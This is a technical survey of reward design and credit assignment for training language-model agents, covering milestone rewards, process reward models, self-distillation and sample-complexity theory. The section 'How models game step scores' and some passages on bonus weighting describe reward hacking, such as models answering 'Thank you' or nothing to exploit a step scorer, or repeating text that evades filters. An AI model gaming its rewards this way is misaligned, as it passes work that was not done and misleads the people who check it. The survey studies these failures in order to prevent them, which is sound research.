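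Wang and colleagues stress that BEACON helped most on long tasks. It solved 92.9% of the longest ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO and 79.5% for GiGPO. But a task counts as long if its ideal solution takes more than seven steps, and the scores for long tasks are identical to those for a single type of task, in which the agent has to handle two objects. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of task type. The researchers also used only one random seed and tested on 128 tasks.

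Further tests suggest that real milestones matter. When the researchers cut attempts at random points instead of at milestones, the small model solved 74.2% of ALFWorld tasks, barely more than with GRPO. It still solved 82.8% when they hid half of the milestones.

Without GRPO's advantage for the final result, however, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that segment credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a subgoal but lead to failure later. Another possible reason is that segment credit is, on average, no higher for reaching a milestone than for missing it. On WebShop, where reaching milestones corresponds more closely to success, the success rate was still 67.9% after the same change, above GRPO's 56.8%.

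### Credit for each transition in TRCA

BEACON gives no segment credit for steps after an attempt's last milestone. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of progress in every transition (the state before an action, the action, and the state after it). When they sampled attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. They judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts still carried a useful signal, a generous count that includes any command the environment could carry out.

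Before training, a large language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each set of tasks, five in each of three categories. In the mug task, they might work like this:

| Category | Example | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The mug comes into view | Positive |
| Execution | The agent picks up or washes the mug | Positive |
| Invalidity | The environment rejects a command | Negative |

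An ordinary program fills in the details of each task and checks the rules after every action, so no model has to judge the steps during training. The program has no access to the correct answer and doesn't predict whether the attempt will succeed.

TRCA turns these checks into two rewards. A basic reward, weighted 0.2, counts every rule that applies to the current action. A "breakthrough" reward, weighted 0.8, counts a positive rule only the first time the agent satisfies it. TRCA adds both to the final reward. It then compares later rewards among attempts that reached similar states, much as GiGPO does, and adds GRPO's advantage.

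The breakthrough reward is the change in the weighted share of positive rules satisfied so far. It resembles potential-based shaping, but the share doesn't return to a fixed value at the end of the task. The rewards add up to the final share, so a failed attempt that satisfied every positive rule still earns the full amount. The agent can't collect the same breakthrough reward twice, but it also doesn't lose the reward if it later undoes its progress, for example by putting the mug back in the wrong room.

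The table compares success rates in the two papers, each of which ran or reported its own figures for GRPO and GiGPO:

| Test and model size | BEACON paper: GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON | TRCA paper: GRPO | GiGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 65.0 | 78.4 |
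| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 72.8 | 83.8 |

On WebShop with the small model, BEACON beat GRPO by 18.8 points and TRCA beat it by only 7.0, mainly because GRPO scored 14.6 points higher in the TRCA paper than in the BEACON paper. With the small model, TRCA beat its closest competitor, GraphGPO, by 2.9 points on WebShop. Its lead on ALFWorld was only 0.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

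TRCA's clearer benefit is speed. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, it reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. This fits the aim of learning before successes become common. On tasks that involve cooling an object, though, TRCA reached 53.8% after 3,840 attempts, slightly below GRPO's 57.7% after 6,400.

### Combining progress with success

The simplest way to combine progress with success is a weighted sum. Suppose the calendar repair has five milestones, such as reproducing the error and writing a new test. A pass earns 1 and each milestone earns 0.4. An agent that fixes the bug directly and reaches only two milestones earns 1.8, which is less than the 2.0 earned by an agent that reaches all five but fails.

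Smaller weights prevent this particular problem. At 0.1 per milestone, all five are worth only 0.5, so any pass earns more than any failure. But training responds to average rewards, and an agent can still do better on average by passing less often. Suppose it can choose between two strategies:

| | Direct repair | Collecting milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 50% | 30% |
| Milestones reached, pass or fail | 2 | 5 |
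| Average reward, pass-or-fail only | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| With 0.1 per milestone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| With 0.1 per milestone, paid only after a pass | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The weighted sum favours collecting milestones, although this strategy passes less often. A hard gate, which adds the bonuses only if the task succeeds, favours the direct repair here. A gate can still favour a strategy with a lower pass rate, but it limits how much lower. If the bonuses can add at most 15% to the reward for a pass, the favoured strategy must pass at least 87% as often as the best one. However, the agent still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

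Nong and colleagues encourage their agent in LexiHorizon to keep searching the web by giving it a bonus for tool calls, but only if its answer scores above zero. A language model scores the answer on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and the main reward is 0.9 times this score. Each tool call adds 0.5% of the main reward, up to 15% after 30 calls. This gate is fairly loose, but the bonus never lifts a worse answer above a better one. A "mostly correct" answer with the maximum bonus earns about 0.78, less than the 0.90 for a fully correct answer with no bonus.

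A small bonus can still have a large effect when the training program standardizes rewards within a group, as LexiHorizon does. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct. The half with 10 tool calls get a reward of 0.945, and the half with 20 get 0.99. Standardizing turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half of the answers had been wrong. As the agent gets better at answering, training on such questions pushes it more strongly to make extra calls, at least up to the limit of 30.

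Penalties for broken rules are a separate part of the reward. For example, LexiHorizon subtracts 0.1 for an invalid tool call and 0.05 for each repetition of content, up to 0.5. A correct but very repetitive answer can therefore score less than a partly correct answer without repetition. TRCA subtracts the penalty at the step where the agent broke the rule, so the agent can learn more precisely what to avoid.

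LexiHorizon raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 51.1% to 59.8% on one web-research test and by two to four points on two others. But the training also gave the agent more room for text and removed old search results, so the gate alone may not explain these gains.

### Reward density and model size

Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the best reward depends on the size of the model. The evidence comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who trained agents on TravelPlanner. In this task, an agent searches for flights, hotels and other details, then writes an itinerary. A program checks it against common-sense rules and firm requirements such as the budget.

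The researchers compared four rewards. The densest gives partial credit for the share of checks met in each of the two categories, a point for each category fully met, and another point for complete success. The second drops the partial credit, and the third is pass-or-fail. The fourth is a curriculum that starts with the densest reward and moves to pass-or-fail. All four score only the finished itinerary, so the denser rewards have more levels but don't provide more frequent feedback.

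The table shows success rates on 1,000 travel tasks and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agents had not trained on:

| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Densest | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| No partial credit | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
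| Pass-or-fail | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

On the travel tasks, the curriculum worked best for the two smaller models, and the densest reward worked best for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance while larger ones do better with a simple dense reward. But the best alternative beat pass-or-fail rewards by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points for the three models, and a different sample of 1,000 tasks would typically shift each score by about 1.5 points.

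The densest reward gave the largest model its best travel score but lowered its accuracy on the factual questions by 5.2 points compared with training on demonstrations alone. The reward without partial credit raised that accuracy by one point.

Pass-or-fail rewards probably worked so well because all the agents had first learned from successful demonstrations. Even the smallest model passed 6.9% of the time before reinforcement learning. If all tasks were equally hard, about 44% of its groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures. For the largest model, the share would be about 83%.

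*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows a different pattern with model size. It compared a milestone reward with a sparse one given only for correct format and gold-medal results, which the agents rarely achieved. The sparse reward did the most harm to the largest model (30 billion parameters), whose rate of valid submissions fell from 100% to 86.4%. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better with it than before reinforcement learning. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent's need for intermediate rewards depends more on how often it succeeds than on its size, and that even a large model needs them if the final reward is almost always out of reach.

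Denser rewards can also reduce the number of attempts needed for training. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned model gave scores at up to eight points during each attempt. Doubling the number of scores while halving the number of attempts gave nearly the same training result.

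## Learned judges of single steps and feedback in words

A program can detect that an agent has picked up a mug and reward that milestone, but it usually cannot tell whether an argument is sound or a search query is sensible. For steps like these, researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score single steps. The method began in mathematics, where people can read a solution line by line and mark the mistakes.

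### People marking mathematical solutions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and all steps from the mistake onward were labelled incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

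The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. The language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model helped choose one. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions with a wrong answer, and the percentage of right answers that rested on at least one wrong step.

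| Training of the model that writes solutions | Reward model used to choose | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| A few examples, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process | 14.1 | 3.5 |
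| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating people, but about three times as many of those right answers rested on faulty reasoning. The choice between the two reward models mattered much less. The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, but its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if reasoning counted as faulty only when both raters found a mistake, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

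OpenAI then collected about 80 times as many labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems. The annotators mostly saw solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since each of these showed an error in that model. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

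Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

Choosing solutions in this way solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, choosing with the process reward model gave a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a small-scale comparison in which only the type of label differed. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. A small set of step labels also performed about as well as a large set of outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found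 so little difference between the two.

Lightman and colleagues used their scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training against a scorer is a harder test of it, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a higher score, including outputs that the scorer rates highly by mistake.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Expert labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. A language model finishes a solution eight times from a given step, and a program checks the eight answers. The step's "soft" label is the share of answers that are right, and its "hard" label is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

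This changes the label's meaning from whether the step is correct to whether a right answer is still within reach. Hard labels are particularly generous, since a step that leads to success only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of a hard label of 1. Training nevertheless used hard labels because they fit the usual software for language models.

The process reward model was trained on about 440,000 labelled solutions and then gave a reward after every step during PPO training. With these step rewards, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model scored only the finished solution. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the outcome reward model. The outcome reward model alone therefore produced more than half of each gain.

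### From lines of algebra to clicks

In agent tasks, the value of a step often becomes clear only later, and a step is often not correct or incorrect in the way that a line of algebra is. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a website. It must first leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal but is necessary. A click on the wrong button may do almost no harm, because the agent can press the back button.

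Sampling continuations could still measure such a click's value, but each continuation needs its own copy of the environment. AgentPRM avoids this by learning from complete attempts. It scores a step by its promise, which is the chance of success after the step, and its progress, which is the change in that chance since the previous step:

**progress = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)**

If each action always has the same result and the only reward comes at the end, progress equals the credit Q(s, a) − V(s) defined earlier. The training uses temporal-difference errors and GAE, as critic training does.

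Training penalizes errors in both promise and progress. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.30 before the agent opens the login page and 0.35 afterwards. One scorer predicts 0.40 and 0.45, and another predicts 0.40 and 0.25. Every prediction is off by 0.10, so both scorers get the same penalty for promise. But the first correctly predicts that the click raises the chance of success by 0.05, while the second predicts that it lowers it by 0.15, so the penalty for progress favours the first. This penalty would not affect a scorer that predicted promise perfectly, since its progress would also be correct.

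The researchers tested AgentPRM mainly by using it to guide a search. At each turn, the search samples eight possible actions for each of its eight partial attempts, then continues with the eight that score highest. The table shows results with a 3-billion-parameter agent on online shopping (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). The figures are average rewards for BabyAI and success rates for the other two.

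| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert attempts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a scorer that labels every step with the final result | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

A version trained on sampled continuations reached 70.5% on WebShop and 88.3 on BabyAI, but its training data took 1.9 and 2.8 times as many tokens, respectively. AgentPRM also made PPO training more stable than the other reward models in the two environments where Xi and colleagues tried it. But the tasks were short, with at most six turns on WebShop and 20 elsewhere, and each test used 100 or fewer. The search needs an environment that can hold several partial attempts at once.

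### Giving the critic the answer

A scorer can judge a step more easily if it has information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an agent that has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. The agent can exchange up to ten messages with a colleague simulated by another language model, and ten hidden tests then determine whether it passes. During training, the scorer sees the reference code, which the agent never does. If that code treats empty input specially, the scorer can recognize that asking about empty input was a good use of a turn.

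The critic is a language model, and its score for a turn is:

**A = average over the turn's tokens of log(critic's probability of the token / original model's probability)**

The researchers trained the critic on pairs of past attempts at the same task, so that its scores add up to more for the better attempt than for the worse one. To train the agent, they then sampled 16 possible messages at each turn and ranked them by the critic's score. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make messages from the top half more likely relative to those from the bottom half.

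The table shows how many of 1,000 test tasks an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved:

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole attempts, with no critic | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL with a critic that outputs a single number | 36.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

Without the reference code, using step scores gave worse results than using none. The critic also needs plenty of data. With only 3,000 past attempts, it did worse than DPO on whole attempts. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the reference code to a language model with no further training and having it compare possible messages. This helped only a little, because the length and format of a message easily skewed the model's judgement of its usefulness.

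SWEET-RL suits tasks with one known solution. Its simulated colleague is meant to want exactly what the reference contains, so a message that leads towards the reference is usually good. If a software bug has several valid fixes, SWEET-RL's critic might penalize an agent for pursuing one that differs from the reference.

### Programs for some turns, judges for others

A designer can use different kinds of scorer for different turns. For a research agent, a program can check whether a search command is valid and whether the results contain the known answer. A judge model can rate what the program cannot check, such as whether the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from what it read.

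*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, a workshop paper, extends GRPO and PPO to use a separate reward for each turn. On search tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, it reports more stable training, faster improvement and higher accuracy than with the original methods.

As with milestones, the developer has to keep the judge's scores from outweighing the final result, for example by limiting their total. Zhang's advice to check critics' estimates against the results of restarts from a restored state also applies to judge models.

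### How models game step scores

A flawed scorer can do harm even when no agent is trained against it. In the AgentPRM experiments, a search with an outcome reward model and a very small agent solved 19.5% of shopping tasks when it kept two partial attempts and tried two actions for each, but 8.0% when it kept eight attempts and tried eight actions for each. A wider search has more chances to find actions that the scorer overrates.

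Training makes such errors more frequent. SWEET-RL averages the critic's score over tokens. When the researchers used the total instead, the agent's messages became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied this problem in mathematics. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train other models. They blame much of the gaming on the usual practice of valuing a step by the sum of all scores from that step onward. Their method, PURE, uses only the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its value, and every later step gets zero.

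The table applies both rules to an invented solution, before subtracting any baseline:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | +0.8 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3. Discusses the plan | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 5. Continues from the error | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
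| 6. Gives a wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, the planning steps earn positive values even though the solution fails. A model can raise its total by planning at greater length and never attempting the calculation, since ten planning steps would earn 8 points. Under PURE, the extra steps add nothing. But a response that stops after step 3 would still have a lowest score of +0.8, so PURE still rewards stopping early.

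In the experiments, training on summed step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. With PURE, the same model reached 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with 48.3% using a pass-or-fail check of the answer. On one of the tests, it matched the accuracy of pass-or-fail training in about 30% as many updates.

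By update 270, the model was gaming the reward again. It began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so it rated these openings as harmless and did not detect that no solution followed. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. It fits with DeepSeek's experience developing R1, when it counted process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt.

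Checking the final answer for a tenth of the training problems prevented this failure. The combination also gave the best average, 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead came from one competition test, where the model scored 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests together, it led by less than one point. Two other models also did best with the combination, beating pass-or-fail training by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Neither gain came mainly from that competition test.

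Training could fail even when some answers were checked. In a run that gave step scores twice their usual weight, a few long, repetitive responses passed the answer check, and the process reward model did not penalize the repetition. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from responses that their software recognized as repetitive, the model being trained began repeating itself in ways the software missed.

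PURE judges a solution by its worst step, which may suit mathematics better than agent tasks. One uncorrected error usually ruins a calculation, but an agent can break a program at turn 30 and repair it at turn 35. Judging that attempt by turn 30 would give the agent little credit for the recovery.

### The agent's own verdict

Reducing feedback to a number also loses much of what a judge or an environment can report. The error message from a failed test can include the input, the expected output and the line that caused the error, while a score of 0 shows only that something went wrong. Some methods instead give the model the feedback in words.

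Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, make the agent write a short assessment before each action of whether it is making progress or has gone off track. This text, called Self-Guide, stays in the agent's input and can influence its next action. During part of the training, the assessment also gives the agent a reward of +0.1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative.

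The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Environment | GRPO | With assessments as text only | With assessments as text and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| WebShop | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |

On WebShop, most of the improvement came from the text itself. The reward contributed more on ALFWorld. The reward does not single out the useful turns, because the training program adds the assessments to the final reward and GRPO then gives the whole attempt one advantage. But it can separate attempts that would otherwise all have scored zero.

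An agent could earn more by praising every action than by succeeding, since 11 positive assessments are worth more than a pass. The researchers limit this risk by changing the assessments' weight during training. The assessments earn nothing for the first 40 updates, gain weight over the next 10, count fully for 20, and then fade out by update 80, leaving only the environment's reward.

### The same model as teacher and student

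On-policy self-distillation makes fuller use of extra information. The agent, acting as the student, attempts a task as usual. The same model then reads the attempt again with something added to its input, such as an error report, a hint or a worked solution. With this addition it acts as the teacher. For each token that the student wrote, the training program calculates:

**gap = log(probability with the extra information) − log(probability without it)**

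In the calendar repair, suppose the student writes a rule that treats every fourth year as a leap year, and an error report later shows that the library now wrongly accepts 29 February 1900. The model gives a key token of the rule a probability of 0.6 without the report and 0.2 with it. The difference in natural log probability is −1.1, which marks the token as a likely mistake. A single attempt yields such a number for every token the student wrote, whereas a pass-or-fail check yields one number for the whole attempt.

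The simplest way to use the teacher is to train the student to match its probabilities, but this worked badly in *AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The teacher's extra information was a short description of useful subgoals and actions, which a program retrieved from a collection by matching keywords. With a 7-billion-parameter model, imitating the teacher raised success on ALFWorld from 12.5% to 32.8%, while GRPO reached 81.2%. On questions that require searching, imitation lowered accuracy from 33.9% to 6.2%. The teacher was not very good to begin with, since the untrained model solved only 23.4% of ALFWorld tasks even with the descriptions in its input.

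AgentOPSD therefore uses the gaps only to adjust GRPO's advantage. It adds up the gaps of all tokens in each turn and keeps a running estimate of the chance of success, which starts at the group's pass rate. A positive total raises this estimate and a negative total lowers it. The turn's credit depends on how far the estimate moves.

Suppose two of eight attempts passed, and four turns in a row were each three times as likely with the extra information as without it. Each turn triples the odds of success. The method gives older turns slightly less weight, but without that adjustment the numbers are:

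| Turn | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.06 |

The fourth turn gets less credit because success already looked likely. Turns that raise the estimate more than average get a larger share of the reward in a passing attempt and a smaller penalty in a failed one. With the paper's settings, AgentOPSD raises or lowers the advantage by less than 50%, so the sign never changes. An advantage of zero also stays at zero, so the agent learns nothing from the extra information when every attempt in a group fails.

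The table compares success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop and accuracy on the search questions, all with the 7-billion-parameter model. SDAR and StepOPSD are other recent ways of combining the teacher's signal with reinforcement learning.

| Method | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher only | 32.8 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 81.2 | 42.0 | 72.6 |
| GRPO plus imitating the teacher | 80.4 | 47.0 | 76.5 |
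| SDAR | 85.9 | 49.0 | 82.8 |
| StepOPSD | 88.4 | 48.2 | 78.1 |
| AgentOPSD | 89.1 | 49.2 | 79.7 |

AgentOPSD clearly improves on GRPO, but it leads the best alternative by less than one point on ALFWorld and the search questions. On WebShop it is behind SDAR. In the figures that Tan and colleagues reproduced, GiGPO, which needs no extra information, solved 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with a model of the same size.

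Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Success on ALFWorld fell to 85.9% when they updated the estimate after every token instead of every turn, and to 82.8% when they used each turn's gap directly, without the running estimate. These differences are hard to interpret because success also varied from 82.0% to 89.1%, with no clear pattern, when they changed how quickly older turns lose weight, which they consider unimportant.

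### When the student has left the right path

The teacher only rates what the student wrote, in the situation the student created. If the student in the calendar repair opens the display code at turn 12, a hint that names the date-handling code makes that choice look unlikely, and the gap is informative. By turn 20, the record contains several edits to the display code, and finishing them may be the most natural next step with or without the hint. The gap then shrinks even though the student is still working in the wrong place. A hint about the right path also gives little information about how to get back to it.

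AgentOPSD's running estimate creates another difficulty, because it rises very little when a good turn follows several bad ones. In the example above, four turns that each cut the odds of success to a third would lower the estimate from 0.25 to 0.004. If the agent then noticed its mistake and took a turn that tripled the odds, the estimate would rise by only 0.008, compared with 0.25 for an equally good turn at the start.

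There is little direct evidence on how quickly the teacher's signal fades. *TurnOPD* (2026), a paper on distillation for agents, cites diagnostic studies in which dense supervision of this kind became unreliable on long attempts. Its method adjusts how many turns the student takes during training and how much each turn counts. It also describes two related remedies. TCOD uses a curriculum over the length of attempts, and SOD changes the weight of the teacher's signal from step to step.

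Wang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for AgentOPSD. Across the six types of ALFWorld task, success was 0.5 points lower for each additional turn in a typical successful attempt, compared with 2.9 points lower under GRPO. But the task types differ in more than length, and all ALFWorld attempts are shorter than a typical software repair.

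## When a pass-or-fail reward is enough

Milestones, learned judges and other sources of step credit take effort to build, and each introduces its own errors. An agent may not need them. Recent theorems limit how much a learner can lose by seeing only one score per attempt, and some successful training runs have relied almost entirely on checking the final result.

### How much data a single total requires

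*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies offline learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts and cannot make new ones. Every step earns a reward, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest average total over H steps. The data include the reward for each step under step feedback, but only the total, R, under outcome feedback.

The learner can try to work backward from the totals. If two attempts differ in one action and their totals differ too, that action must be the reason. More generally, the learner picks, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals:

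**r̂ = the r that minimizes Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²**

It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for step feedback. With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards misjudge a policy's average total by at most a constant times

**H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(M/δ) / n)**

Here n is the number of attempts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. To keep this error fixed, n needs to grow at most in proportion to H³. A task with ten times as many steps may therefore need up to a thousand times as many attempts, which is a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would require.

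C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that pair. Suppose a task has 50 separate choices between two options. The attempts in the data made each choice by coin flip, and the new policy always chooses correctly. Each correct choice appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2. A completely correct attempt appears only once in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) attempts. A straightforward analysis of outcome feedback would depend on 2⁵⁰, whereas the theorem depends on C.

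Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many extra attempts outcome feedback requires. In their setting, each of H steps earns between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as H. To find a policy within ε of the best one, their algorithm needs about H⁴ · C/ε² attempts, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ in the worst case. The corresponding lower limit for step feedback is H³/ε², so outcome feedback requires about H times as many attempts, or 50 times as many for a 50-step task, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their worst case, the environment is completely predictable and offers only two actions per step, so the extra attempts are needed purely because the rewards are added together.

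### When the score is not a sum

These results assume that each step adds its own part to the total. A pass-or-fail task does not obviously work that way, since a good search at turn 3 of the calendar repair does not earn a fiftieth of a pass. Ren and Xie also analyse a score that is 1 only if every step succeeds:

**R = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_H, with each r equal to 0 or 1**

For this score, any offline algorithm may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even in a predictable environment where C is at most 2, because almost all the recorded attempts fail and the failures look alike. By their formula, the average shortfall from the best policy is at least ¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)) in the worst case. Guaranteeing a shortfall below one-eighth therefore takes more than 262,000 attempts at 20 steps and more than 280 trillion at 50.

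A pass-or-fail result can also be written as a sum in which every step earns zero except the last. The final state then has to record everything the check depends on, such as whether an early edit broke the program. Step feedback consists of 49 zeros and the result, so it is no more informative than the result alone, and both kinds of feedback are equally poor. In the coin-flip example, the final state in which every choice was right occurs once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so C rises from 2 to 2⁵⁰. This description is more realistic for a language model, whose state is the whole text so far.

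The theorems therefore show that learning from outcome rewards need not be exponentially harder just because the step rewards are hidden. They do not guarantee that the data will contain any successes. A milestone such as "the mug is in hand" gives the learner new information about what tends to lead to success, so it is more than a hidden part of the final score.

### Agents that collect their own data

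An agent in training is not limited to old attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that chooses what to try next. Their bound depends on coverability, the smallest C that any single dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration. With totals between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

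**C_cov · d · H³ / ε²**

attempts, where d reflects how complicated the candidate reward and value functions are. The algorithm looks for the most optimistic explanation of all the totals so far, then tries the policy that this explanation recommends. Either the policy does well or the attempt exposes a mistake in the explanation. To locate the mistake, the learner repeats the attempt H times, each time switching to a fixed reference policy at a different step.

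The bound is useful only if coverability is moderate. If any of 2⁵⁰ sequences of choices could be the right one, and the state records the whole sequence, coverability is 2⁵⁰.

Outcome feedback can fail even over a short horizon. Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem where it is exponentially worse than step feedback, even though the learner knows exactly how the environment behaves. The rewards depend on d features, combined in a weighted sum and passed through a fixed curve. With step feedback, known algorithms can exploit this simple structure and need about d²/ε² attempts. With outcome feedback, the number grows exponentially with d.

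### Why enough data is not the same as an efficient method

All these bounds are on the number of attempts, not the amount of computation. In each round, the algorithm from Chen and colleagues has to search all combinations of candidate reward and value functions, which they acknowledge is computationally inefficient. They give a simpler version for predictable environments. The guarantees also require the set of candidates to contain a good approximation of the true functions.

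Small changes to the learning method can remove the guarantee. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first estimates the reward function and then plans with it can get stuck, never making the attempts that would correct its estimate, so in the worst case no number of attempts is enough.

GRPO works differently from all of these algorithms. It does not fit a reward function to past totals, it normally discards attempts soon after using them, and it explores only through the randomness of its own policy. The training procedure can make a large difference even when the reward stays the same. Motwani and colleagues prove that a curriculum can reduce the growth in the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial. Jia and colleagues likewise suggest that any observed advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms.

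They also show how a developer with a verifier and the ability to restart attempts can derive valid step rewards from final results. The reward for an action is its credit, Q(s, a) − V(s), measured with any fixed policy finishing the attempt. These credits satisfy:

**average total credit = pass rate of the new policy − pass rate of the fixed policy**

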